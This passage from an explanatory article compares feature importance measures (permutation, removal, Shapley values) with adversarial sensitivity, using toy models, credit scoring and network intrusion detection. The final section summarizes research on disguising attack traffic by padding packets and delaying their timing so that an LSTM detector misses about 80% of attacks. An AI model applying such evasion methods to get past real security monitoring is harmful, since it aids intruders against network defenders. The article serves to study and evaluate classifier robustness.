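# Feature importance and adversarial sensitivity in evaluating classifiers

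## Two questions about a classifier's features

A classifier is a function that labels a case based on its features, for example labelling an email "spam" or "not spam". Features are the classifier's input variables, such as the length of a network packet, the brightness of a pixel, or the presence of a certain word. Developers fit a classifier to labelled examples, then measure its accuracy, the share of cases it labels correctly, on a test set kept out of training. The test set represents the data distribution, the probabilities with which inputs and labels occur in ordinary use.

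Someone who wants to know which features "matter" to a classifier may have either of two questions in mind. How much does a feature contribute to the accuracy, averaged over the data distribution? The usual name for the answer is feature importance. Or: how far could a person who is free to change the feature change the output? That is the feature's adversarial sensitivity. Importance is an average over inputs that occur. Sensitivity is a maximum over changes that somebody could make, and those changes may lead to inputs that the data never contain. (Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, proposed the term "feature sensitivity" while studying detectors of network attacks.)

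A toy classifier with three features shows that the two questions can have different answers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Feature x1 equals y, and x3 is a copy of x1. Feature x2 is +0.05 or −0.05 with equal chance, independently of the label and the other features. The classifier f computes the score x1 + 10·x2 and predicts its sign. Since x1 is ±1 and 10·x2 is ±0.5, the score is ±0.5 or ±1.5 and always has the same sign as y, so f is always correct.

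### Importance as an average

Permutation importance is the accuracy that a classifier loses when random draws from a feature's own values in the data replace the feature's real values. Write X for a random input, Y for its label, and X′ for the same input with a fresh, independent draw in place of feature i. Then

permutation importance of i = Pr( f(X) = Y ) − Pr( f(X′) = Y ).

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced the measure for classifiers that take a vote among many decision trees. He shuffled one variable's values among the examples that a tree had not seen in training, ran those examples down the tree, and recorded the percentage increase in error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any fixed model and any measure of loss. They compare the expected loss after scrambling a feature with the original loss,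 either as a ratio (2 means the loss doubles, 1 means it stays the same) or as a difference. Because f makes no errors, the ratio would divide by zero, so only the difference can be used.

In the toy classifier, a redrawn x1 has the wrong sign half the time, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50% and the permutation importance of x1 is 50 points. Redrawing x2 does not lower accuracy, and redrawing x3 doesn't either, because f does not use x3.

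The zero permutation importance of x2 has little to do with f. Redrawing x2 replaces one coin toss with another, which leaves the joint distribution of features and label unchanged, so every classifier has the same accuracy before and after. A classifier with a weight of 1,000 on x2 would be bad, but x2 would still have a permutation importance of zero. The argument requires x2 to be independent of the other features and the label taken together, not just of each one separately. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard counterexample, in which the features are two fair coins and the label is 1 when exactly one of them shows heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, yet scrambling either one ruins the predictions.

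Removal importance compares two classifiers:

removal importance of i = Pr( f(X) = Y ) − Pr( g(X without i) = Y ),

where g is what the same training procedure produces from data that lack feature i. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. It does not hold the fitted model fixed, a difference from most other importance scores that *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. For Fisher and colleagues it follows that the number does not measure how much either model relies on the feature. They call it the reliance of the training algorithm. It also costs more to compute, as *xplainfi* (2026), a description of a software package for such scores, notes: permutation needs one fitted model, while removal needs another fit for each feature.

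Without x1, a sensible training procedure uses x3 instead and loses no accuracy, so the removal importance of x1 is zero. The removal importances of x2 and x3 are also zero, but dropping all three features would reduce accuracy to chance. Removing x1 and x3 together lowers accuracy by 50 points, which is why the software also offers a version of the measure that removes whole groups of features.

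Breiman found the same effect in real diabetes records. Scrambling variable 2 raised the error most, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used variable 2 alone misclassified 29.7% of test cases, compared with 23.1% for a forest that used all the variables. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so it looks important when scrambled but adds almost nothing once the forest has variable 2.

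Permutation can also produce inputs that never occur in the data. For example, redrawing x1 while leaving x3 unchanged can give x1 = +1, x3 = −1. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) objects that the procedure therefore tests the model partly in regions where it had no training examples. This can distort importance scores. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on simulated data in which two features were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the target. The fitted model contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2 (their features, not the toy ones). On real inputs the two parts cancel, but permuting either feature stops them from cancelling, so both useless features receive a positive importance. Permutation importance therefore partly measures what sensitivity measures, the model's response to inputs outside the data, but only for the combinations that shuffling happens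 to produce.

Conditional permutation importance removes that leak. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) defines it by drawing the replacement from the values that are plausible given all the other features. The paper uses a version for single inputs, since a population average can hide the places where a feature matters, and lists three reasons it can be zero. The model may not use the feature for that input, the other features may determine its value, or all its plausible values may lead to the same output. The toy classifier has an example of each, though only the first rules out an attack. It ignores x3, x3 determines x1, and both plausible values of x2 give the same label.

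Importance is also a property of a particular model, not of the task. The classifiers sign(x1) and sign(x3) are as accurate as f, but x1 has a permutation importance of 50 points in the first and zero in the second. Fisher and colleagues recommend reporting the range of importance across all models that predict about equally well. Similarly, any weight on x2 between −20 and 20 leaves the accuracy at 100%, so nothing in the data favors a weight of zero over 10 or 19 during training.

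### Sensitivity as a maximum

The permitted changes to an input x, written A(x), are the altered inputs that a given person can produce from x within their constraints and resources. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered by permitted changes so that the classifier gets it wrong. For example, the input x1 = +1, x2 = +0.05, x3 = +1 has the label +1. Moving x2 to −0.2 lowers the score from 1.5 to −1, so f predicts −1. The true label is still +1, because x2 has no bearing on it. If the change had also altered the true label, the new prediction would be correct and the altered input would not be an adversarial example.

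Single-feature sensitivity at an input x is the smallest change to feature i alone that flips the predicted label:

d(i, x) = the smallest |v − xᵢ| for which f(x with v in place of xᵢ) ≠ f(x).

A small d means a sensitive feature, and d is infinite if no value of the feature flips the label. For the toy classifier, d is the absolute value of the score divided by the feature's weight. Flipping a label through x1 requires moving x1 by just over 0.5 or just over 1.5, depending on how the coin for x2 landed. For x2, the distances are 0.05 and 0.15. No value of x3 flips the label, so its d is infinite.

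Exposure turns this into one number for a whole data distribution and a set S of features. It is the share of correctly classified inputs whose label somebody can flip by permitted changes to the features in S:

exposure of S = Pr( some z in A(X) that differs from X only in S has f(z) ≠ Y, given that f(X) = Y ).

Exposure is also an average over inputs, but it uses a search for the worst permitted change to each input, whereas permutation importance uses a random draw. Research on formal explanations has a nearly identical concept. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) defines a "weak contrastive explanation" of a prediction as a set of features for which some change to those features alone changes the output. Exposure is the share of correctly classified inputs for which S is such a set when only permitted changes are considered.

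If anyone can set x2 to any value between −1 and 1, x2's exposure is 100%, because they can choose a value below −0.1 for an input with label +1 and a value above 0.1 for an input with label −1. The table lists this alongside the other measures, and its last column covers the case in which nobody can change x1.

| Feature | Permutation importance | Removal importance | Smallest flipping change | Exposure, any value from −1 to 1 allowed | Exposure, same range but x1 locked |
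|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 50 points | 0 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 100% | 0% |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 or 0.15 | 100% | 100% |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the reverse case, an important feature with no exposure. Suppose x1 comes from a sealed instrument that only the classifier's operator can read or adjust. Redrawing x1 on the test set still lowers accuracy by 50 points, because permutation importance is computed from stored data, regardless of who controls the instrument. But nobody outside can use x1 to flip a prediction. A patient's age is a similar feature in a model of surgical risk, provided nobody falsifies the record. Much of the model's accuracy may depend on age, but neither the patient nor the surgeon can change it.

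The two measures are partly connected. If someone can set feature i to any value that occurs in the data, then the exposure of i is at least as large as its permutation importance. Redrawing the feature's values lowers accuracy only when a correctly classified input receives a value that flips its classification, and a person who can choose the value can choose that one. So a feature that is both important and freely settable is always exposed. The reverse inequality does not hold in general, as x2 shows, so low importance does not imply low risk, though people are tempted to infer this in practice.

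An older literature gives "sensitivity" a different meaning. In the standard version, described in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues, 2014), it is the squared slope of the output with respect to a feature, averaged over the test data. For the toy score, this gives 1 for x1, 100 for x2 and 0 for x3. Ranking x2 first is a useful warning, but the measure doesn't account for how far anyone can move the feature. If x2 could move by at most 0.04, its exposure would be zero even though its slope would be the same.

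The slope is useful in practice as a filter. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) computes the size of the slope for each feature and looks for features that have a large slope but are unimportant in a reference model. The method then retrains the model with a penalty on those features. In the toy classifier, this rule would pick out x2, and a penalty that drove its weight to zero would not reduce accuracy.

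### Who may change what

Permutation importance can be calculated from a model and a data set. Exposure is undefined unless we also specify how a person can change the feature, so the same feature of the same model can have several correct exposure values. In the toy classifier, the exposure of x2 is zero if a person can move it by less than 0.05. It is 50% if they can move it by between 0.05 and 0.15, because the coin toss already counts against the label in half the inputs, and 100% if they can move it further. If they can only choose between the two values that occur in the data, exposure is zero regardless of how far they can move x2.

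The smallest change that flips the classification also depends on the units. If x2 is recorded in thousandths, the distances become 50 and 150, which makes x2 look much harder to attack than x1. Comparing distances across features makes sense only after someone has specified how hard it is for the attacker to change each feature by one unit. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) accordingly treats the situation as a formal game, in which the analyst has to write down an action space and a cost function for both the attacker and the defender. The cost function also determines which errors count. One attacker may gain from any mistake, while another, who wants a face-recognition system to admit him as a particular employee, gains only from one specific label. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) criticizes most publications on such attacks for not stating the attacker's goals and capabilities.

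Much of the early work on adversarial examples implicitly assumed that the attacker starts from a given image and may alter it only so slightly that a human would not notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the phrase "adversarial example" requires a clear concept of an adversary, and that real adversaries often face looser constraints. Some can submit anything that would look like a real input to a human, and some can submit anything at all. The paper also distinguishes attackers who must work with a starting input drawn from the data distribution from attackers who may choose one. The definition of exposure above assumes the first kind. An attacker who may choose needs only one exposed input, so keeping exposure to 1% offers very little protection.

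Importance scores also have hidden assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions, scores such as Shapley values that divide one particular output among the features, depend on what the method substitutes for an absent feature. A default substitute at least gives a number that describes the model on some reference data, whereas a default set of permitted changes, used when measuring adversarial sensitivity, describes an attacker who may not exist.

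### Which use needs which measure

Someone who wants a smaller or cheaper classifier needs removal importance, computed for groups wherever features overlap, because it measures how much accuracy will remain after retraining. Someone debugging a classifier already in service needs permutation importance, which concerns that fixed model. If f began to fail, the first thing to check would be the instrument that measures x1, because f still relies on x1 even though a retrained model could manage with x3.

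Scientific inference is more demanding because it uses the model to learn about the world. Ewald and colleagues analyze a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. Permutation and removal put several of the same features in their top six, but in different orders. They explain that if a model predicts as well as possible, a non-zero removal importance shows that a feature carries information about rentals that the other features don't. A high permutation importance may mean only that the feature varies together with others. A zero under either measure does not prove that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, because the feature can affect the outcome's spread without changing its average, and a model that correctly predicts averages will then not use it.

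A person subject to a classifier's decision instead needs to know which of the changes she can make would alter the output, and how hard each would be to make. Telling her that x1 dominates the model is useless if she cannot change x1. The relevant quantity for her is therefore the smallest change that flips the output, counting only changes she is able to make.

Importance scores can mislead people who care about reliability, even if they have no attacker in mind. Fisher and colleagues suggest that importance can identify the variables that must be measured with high precision. That advice would fail for x2, which has zero importance even though an instrument error of 0.2 in the wrong direction flips any prediction f makes. Permutation misses this because it never tests readings outside the feature's normal range, and errors that resemble the feature's normal variation do no harm.

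A security evaluation should measure the worst case over the changes that an actual opponent can make. It is still easy to start from importance, because the ranking is already available. For example, *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage* (2026) tested how manipulation affects a detector of network attacks by taking the features with the highest permutation importance and clipping their values in malicious traffic to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of harmless traffic. This is a reasonable simulation of an attacker who imitates ordinary traffic on the detector's main predictors. As a general test of sensitivity, however, it would miss x2. The ranking would not select x2, and even if it did, the clipping would keep x2 between −0.05 and 0.05, where it does not change any predictions.

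## Credit scoring and the features that would change a loan decision

A credit-scoring model predicts whether an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and the lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk is too high. A refused applicant may want to know why she got her score and what she could change to get the loan. Shapley values, which divide her score among the features, are a popular way to answer the first question. Whether they also help with the second depends on how the calculation fills in features that it treats as unknown.

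### Dividing one prediction among the features

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its players. To apply it to a model, treat the features as players who join one at a time in random order. Let v(S) stand for the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Each feature gets credit for the change in v at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

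φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) ].

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write this out for three features:

φ₁ = ⅓ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ⅙ [v(1,2) − v(2)] + ⅙ [v(1,3) − v(3)] + ⅓ [v(1,2,3) − v(2,3)].

Feature 1 joins first in two of the six orders and last in two, so each of these cases has a weight of ⅓. It joins after feature 2 alone in one order and after feature 3 alone in another, so each of these cases has a weight of ⅙. The values of all the features add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. With M features there are 2^M sets to evaluate. Aas and colleagues consider this intractable beyond about ten features, so software usually works with a sample of the sets.

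The appeal of the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. No other division has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. But the theorem is about v, and a credit model does not come with a v. It needs a number in every field and has no output for a half-empty application. Somebody has to decide what v(S) means, and there are two main candidates:

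observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

Here x is the applicant's input, x_S is the known part of that input, and X is a random input from the data. Suppose the applicant's income is known but her savings are not. The observational form averages the output over the savings of people with her income, while the interventional form averages it over everyone's savings. The two agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee, whose SHAP software made these attributions popular, defined v by the observational form in 2017 but computed the interventional form as an approximation. For a time, many users therefore had the observational definition but interventional values.

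### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The difference is easiest to see in a linear model with two features, f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Let both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r, and let them be jointly normal. The expected value of one feature given the other is then r times the other. This gives the four observational values

v(∅) = 0

v(1) = b₁x₁ + b₂·r·x₁

v(2) = b₂x₂ + b₁·r·x₂

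v(1,2) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂.

Feature 1 joins first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

= ½ [b₁x₁ + b₂·r·x₁] + ½ [b₁x₁ − b₁·r·x₂]

= b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂).

The interventional calculation replaces the unknown feature by its overall mean of zero, so the terms with r disappear and φ₁ = b₁x₁.

A model with b = (0, 1) ignores feature 1. For an applicant with x = (1, 1) and r = 0.8, the observational values are 0.4 for feature 1 and 0.6 for feature 2, while the interventional values are 0 and 1. If the applicant changes feature 1 from 1 to 0 and leaves feature 2 alone, the output stays at 1, but the observational value of feature 1 falls to 0 and that of feature 2 rises to 1. The original observational values could therefore lead her to work on feature 1 because it had 40% of the credit, even though changing it has no effect on the output.

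Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, derive the observational values of linear models with any number of jointly normal features and show the same effect in health records. They used data on 25,535 people from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero because the model did not use it, but its observational value was not zero because it is correlated with the features that the model did use. Including it in the explanation also lowered the relative importance of the other four features. An observational explanation therefore depends partly on which features the analyst includes, even if the model does not use them.

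### The LendingClub test

Chen and colleagues also compared the two forms of Shapley value on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of default as a weighted sum of the features. For each applicant, they ranked the features using each form. They then set up to ten features to their average values, in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log-odds after each step. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more.

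This demonstration is useful, but its outcome follows almost entirely from algebra. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is bᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), as Chen and colleagues note, and setting the feature to its mean removes that amount from the log-odds. Ranking features by interventional value therefore ranks them by the effect of the change the test makes, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment shows how much worse the observational ranking does on this test, but it cannot show that the interventional ranking would do better with a nonlinear model or a different kind of change.

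The changes were also hypothetical. The features included the applicant's age, the number of open bank accounts and the amount requested. An applicant can request a smaller loan but cannot change her age to the average, and the test does not specify which changes are permitted. If she is already at the average on a feature, the test shows no gain from changing it, even if she could easily move past the average.

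### When credit for correlated features is useful

Observational Shapley values did better in a task where the particular model didn't matter. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a response to a drug. The response was the sum of the activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes determined it. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, using the observational and interventional forms separately. At every cutoff, the observational ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking.

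The Lasso tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops the true gene, that gene's interventional value is zero, but it still gets some observational value, because observational values spread credit over the group. Biologists can get a similar benefit without observational values by changing the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which uses a second penalty to spread the coefficients over correlated genes, the interventional values also found more true genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the observational values took six hours on a laptop.

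A regulator who suspects discrimination may also want importance assigned to features the model doesn't use. A lender can delete sex from the data and still have a model that reproduces its effect through other features. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that interventional values can fail to reveal such a dependence. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its use of sex. The second model matched the first model's predictions on 98.5% of the data, but its average interventional value for sex was zero. The observational values were similar for both models.

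Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, draw the opposite warning from the same property. If a rule forbids using sex in a model, and the model doesn't use it, an observational explanation may still give sex a substantial value and lead an auditor to accuse the lender of breaking the rule. Both warnings are right, because they concern different rules. The interventional value is evidence about whether the model uses sex as an input, while the observational value is evidence about whether its decisions carry information about sex, which can also happen for innocent reasons.

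Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test that trains a second classifier to predict an applicant's group from the Shapley values of the other features, so the excluded attribute needs no score. A model fails if the predictions are better than chance, which is taken to mean that it treats the groups differently, even when their approval rates are the same. The test can expose biases that cancel out in the final decision. But a model that uses income will tend to fail wherever incomes differ between groups, so a failure doesn't show whether the feature is legitimate.

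### Two models that agree on the data

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, give a clear example of what observational values cannot detect. They construct two logistic models with four features, one with coefficients [5, 0, 3, 1] and the other with [0, 5, 3, 1]. Features 3 and 4 are independent of all other features, and the correlation between features 1 and 2 can be varied. When it is 1, the two features are identical in the data, so the models make the same predictions on that data. When it is slightly lower, the predictions are nearly the same for most inputs.

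The formula above shows what happens to the attributions of the log-odds. For r = 0.9 and an applicant with features (1, 1, 0, 0), both models give log-odds of 5.

| Model | Observational values of features 1 and 2 | Interventional values of features 1 and 2 | Smallest drop in feature 1 that changes the sign | Smallest drop in feature 2 that changes the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 0, 3, 1] | 2.75 and 2.25 | 5 and 0 | just over 1 | none |
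| [0, 5, 3, 1] | 2.25 and 2.75 | 0 and 5 | none | just over 1 |

If the models output the log-odds of default and each lender refuses anyone above zero, the applicant can get a loan from the first lender by reducing feature 1 and from the second by reducing feature 2. Observational values would barely help her tell the lenders apart, and at r = 1 they would not help at all. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the two models' observational attributions were almost identical at a correlation of 1, while their interventional attributions could differ widely. The gap between the methods narrowed as the correlation fell, because the models' predictions on the data then began to differ too.

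Lin and colleagues consider this stability an advantage in some settings. They distinguish a weak form of "implementation invariance", in which two models get the same attributions if they agree on every conceivable input, from a strong form, in which agreement on realistic inputs is enough. Only observational values have the strong form. The strong form protects an audit against someone who changes the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs to manipulate the explanation. But those inputs may be the ones that matter to an applicant or an attacker.

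The protection can weaken the guarantee against giving two nearly identical applicants quite different explanations. Lin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how fast attributions can change as the input changes. For interventional values, the limit is proportional to L, the model's steepest slope. For observational values, it is proportional to L + 2BM, where B is a bound on the size of the output and M measures how quickly the plausible values of the unknown features shift with the known ones. M can be large when features are strongly correlated, which makes the guarantee much weaker. These are worst-case limits, and the changes Lin and colleagues observed were much smaller.

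### The dispute over impossible inputs

The case for the interventional form depends on what counts as a cause. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, regardless of what causes what outside the computer. To find out what one number does, we should set it and leave the others alone, as in an experiment. The interventional form does this by drawing the unknown features from their ordinary joint distribution, which keeps their correlations with each other but breaks their correlations with the known features. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the supposed approximation in SHAP was the right quantity from the start, and that attempts to "improve" it by modeling the correlations were a mistake.

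Sundararajan and Najmi's simplest example has two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the first one. When both features are 1, each gets an observational Shapley value of ¼, although the second has no effect on the output. Their Dummy axiom rules this out by requiring that a feature the model never uses get zero. The Shapley theorem has a similar property, but it applies to the value function v, and the observational v can change when an unused feature becomes known. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven all received observational credit.

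They also found that if each of an applicant's feature values is unique in the data, a direct calculation gives every feature the same attribution, because any one value identifies her. Tiny random errors in the records are enough to produce this result. Smoothing helps, but the attributions then depend on how much the analyst smooths. They prefer a third form, which fills in the unknown features from one chosen reference input. Averaging that form over references drawn from the data gives the interventional value.

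Aas and colleagues object that features in real data are very rarely independent, and that explanations which assume independence can be badly wrong even for a linear model. However, they measure the error against the observational value, which advocates of interventional values don't accept as the true answer. By that standard, the interventional values 0 and 1 in the two-feature example are wrong and 0.4 and 0.6 are right.

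Frye and colleagues make a more independent argument. The interventional form joins part of one person's record to part of another's, so, like permutation importance, it can test the model on combinations that never occur. The attribution may then reflect arbitrary outputs. They tested this on a synthetic problem with a known answer, in which each data point had 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden binary variable. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give the five largest values to those five features. The interventional explanations failed in about a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise, because joining two normal points can create an outlier. The observational explanations failed far less often.

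They also used survey data on drug use to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and divided the resulting accuracy among the features. The observational values of a single model, averaged over the data, agreed with this division. This links the observational form to removal importance, although here the average covers all subsets. It also supports the view that observational values describe which features carry information about the outcome.

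Whether an impossible combination is a defect depends on who might produce it. An applicant who falsifies her income and leaves the rest of the form unchanged submits exactly the kind of spliced record to which Frye and colleagues object, so the model's response to that record matters in her case. But an applicant who really gets a better-paid job will probably also change her savings and the amount she borrows. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out a related limit of the interventional form, which ignores how features affect each other in the world. It therefore captures only the direct effect of each input and misses a root cause that acts through other features. The paper's method includes causal links between features, so those links must be known.

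*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers a compromise that bases the explanation on both the model and the density of the data. Its version of the Dummy axiom requires zero credit for a feature only when neither the model's output nor the density varies with it. Including the density keeps unlikely inputs from dominating the explanation, but a feature the model ignores can again receive credit.

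Neither side has won the dispute. Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that the choice should depend on the application, and Sarpong and Commey largely agree in their 2026 taxonomy, which is based on a literature search through the end of 2024. They link the interventional form to debugging and the observational form to predictive importance, and they consider it usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct. They recommend that anyone who reports Shapley values name the form. Choosing by application favors interventional values over observational ones for a refused applicant, because she wants a different decision from this lender's model, but it does not show that interventional values are good enough for her.

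### Improving and gaming

Changing a feature can change the model's prediction without changing the applicant's ability to repay. If she pays off a debt, her predicted risk and her real risk may both fall. If she opens a bank account only because the model predicts lower risk for people with more accounts, her predicted risk falls but her real risk stays the same. Of these two changes, only the new account can produce an adversarial example, and it does so if the model then approves a loan it was right to refuse.

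Hardt and colleagues model this kind of gaming in *Strategic Classification* (2015). One player, Jury (here the lender), publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant (here the applicants), sees it and can change each input x to another input z at a cost c(x, z). Applicants make the change that leaves them best off after costs. Jury wants its decisions to match the labels of the original inputs, so the game treats every change as gaming. In the terms used earlier, the cost function determines the permitted changes, which are those that cost an applicant less than the loan is worth to her.

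A lender can respond to gaming by raising its threshold. Suppose that applicants with an initial score of at least 0 are creditworthy, and that anyone will pay to raise their score by up to 0.5 if this gets them the loan. With a threshold of 0, everyone who starts at −0.5 or above gets a loan. With a threshold of 0.5, exactly the creditworthy applicants do, but those who start between 0 and 0.5 have to pay for a change that makes them no more likely to repay. If a poorer group can afford to raise its scores by only 0.2, its creditworthy members who start between 0 and 0.3 are refused. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) concludes more generally that making a classifier more robust to gaming can widen the gap between the costs it imposes on disadvantaged and advantaged groups.

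Hardt and colleagues show that for arbitrary costs, even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard to find, so there is probably no efficient general method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even local optima, solutions that small changes cannot improve, are hard to find. For a restricted class of "separable" costs, the best classifier is a simple threshold, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls that restriction strong and somewhat unrealistic. Lenders may also not know the costs at all. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a lender who sees only the altered applications and has to adjust the classifier from one applicant to the next.

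Explanations can help applicants game a credit score because they reveal part of the classifier. In a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the mean. Anyone who knows the mean can divide by that difference to recover the coefficient. The explanation that best tells an honest applicant what to change is therefore also the most useful to someone who wants to game the score. Neither form of Shapley value distinguishes changes that improve repayment from changes that only raise the score, because doing so requires knowing which features affect repayment, and the model and its input data do not contain that information.

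### An average, even when it is interventional

Interventional values describe the model's actual response to its inputs, but they compare the applicant with the average of the data. Sensitivity depends on the best change available to her, so interventional values don't measure it.

For example, let the approval score be 3x₁ + x₂, with both features averaging 0 and approval at a score of 0 or more. An applicant with x = (0, −1) has a score of −1, so the lender refuses her. The interventional values are 0 for feature 1 and −1 for feature 2, which attributes the refusal entirely to feature 2. She could get the loan by raising feature 2 by 1, but also by raising feature 1 by only a third. Feature 1's attribution is zero only because she is average on it, and for the same reason the LendingClub procedure of moving features to their means would not change it. Which route is better for her depends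 on how hard each change would be, which the attribution doesn't measure.

The same averaging can leave a feature out of every applicant's explanation. In the toy classifier from the first section, with score x1 + 10·x2, someone who can set x2 to any value between −1 and 1 can flip every prediction. But if we explain the predicted label, the interventional value of x2 is zero for every input in the data, because the calculation uses only the x2 values that occur there, +0.05 and −0.05, and neither ever changes the label.

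## Network intrusion detection and attacks through apparently unimportant features

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alarm when it finds an attack. Encryption hides the content of much of this traffic, so many systems rely on features that remain visible, such as packet sizes and timing. The sender controls some of these features and can give them values that ordinary traffic rarely has. Hartl and colleagues built such a detector in 2019 and concluded that attackers could get past it by altering features that contribute little to its accuracy. Whether both features they altered contribute little depends on how one measures importance.

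### The detector and its data

The detector classifies flows, which are sequences of packets that share a protocol, a pair of network addresses and a pair of port numbers. The port numbers identify the programs at the two ends. For each packet, the detector receives 15 features: the source port, the destination port, the protocol, the packet length, the interarrival time (the time since the previous packet in the flow), the direction, and nine flags. The flags are part of TCP, a common protocol for reliable connections, and mark events such as opening (SYN) or resetting (RST) a connection.

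The classifier is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps information from earlier steps. It has three layers of 512 neurons. It makes a prediction after every packet, so it can raise an alarm before the flow ends, whereas detectors that use summary statistics of the whole flow have to wait for the last packet.

Hartl and colleagues used two public datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15, each with more than two million flows of harmless and malicious traffic from test networks. They trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The detector classified 99.7% of flows correctly on CIC-IDS-2017 and 98.3% on UNSW-NB15.

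The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because attacks make up only about 3.6% of the flows in UNSW-NB15, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 96% accurate. The LSTM found 72.6% of the attack flows, and 78.6% of its alarms were correct. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* that accuracy is misleading on unbalanced data, which are common in this field.

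### What the attacker may change

An altered attack is useful only if it still works. Changing a TCP flag, for example, may violate the protocol and break the connection. Hartl and colleagues therefore let the attacker change only the length and interarrival time of packets the attacker sends. For botnet and backdoor traffic, they allow these changes in both directions because the attacker controls both ends.

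Hartl and colleagues let the attacker only pad or delay packets, so packet length and interarrival time can increase but not decrease. A shorter packet would carry less information, and a shorter interarrival time might require the network to deliver data faster than is physically possible. Some reductions in interarrival time would be feasible, but Hartl and colleagues ruled them all out because working out which ones is complicated.

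To disguise a flow X, they search for a permitted flow X̃ that minimizes

d(X, X̃) + κ · max( Z(X̃), δ ).

Here d is the sum of the absolute changes, and Z is the classifier's raw score, which is positive for "attack" and negative for "benign". The first term keeps the changes small, the second pushes the score down until it reaches δ, and the constant κ balances the two. Hartl and colleagues chose δ = −0.2, which corresponds to a 55% probability of "benign", because the network between attacker and victim adds some noise to the timing, and a flow exactly on the boundary might then be classified as an attack. After each step, the search moves any forbidden value back into the permitted range.

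They disguised about 80% of attack samples using changes of a size they considered acceptable. This is roughly the two features' joint exposure among attack flows, and a better search could only raise it. However, the search changed both features together, so we can't tell from this result how far an attacker would get by changing interarrival time alone.

The results also varied by type of attack. Even under the strongest alterations, the detector caught at least 66% of port scans through a firewall (attempts to find open ports on a protected machine). SlowHTTPTest, a slow denial-of-service attack, was easy to detect in its original form but also easy to disguise, so high detection rates on unaltered traffic did not guarantee robustness.

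### Two importance scores for the same features

Hartl and colleagues measured feature importance in two ways. One, "input perturbation", is permutation importance that keeps the replacement values for ports and protocol constant within each flow, as the real values are.

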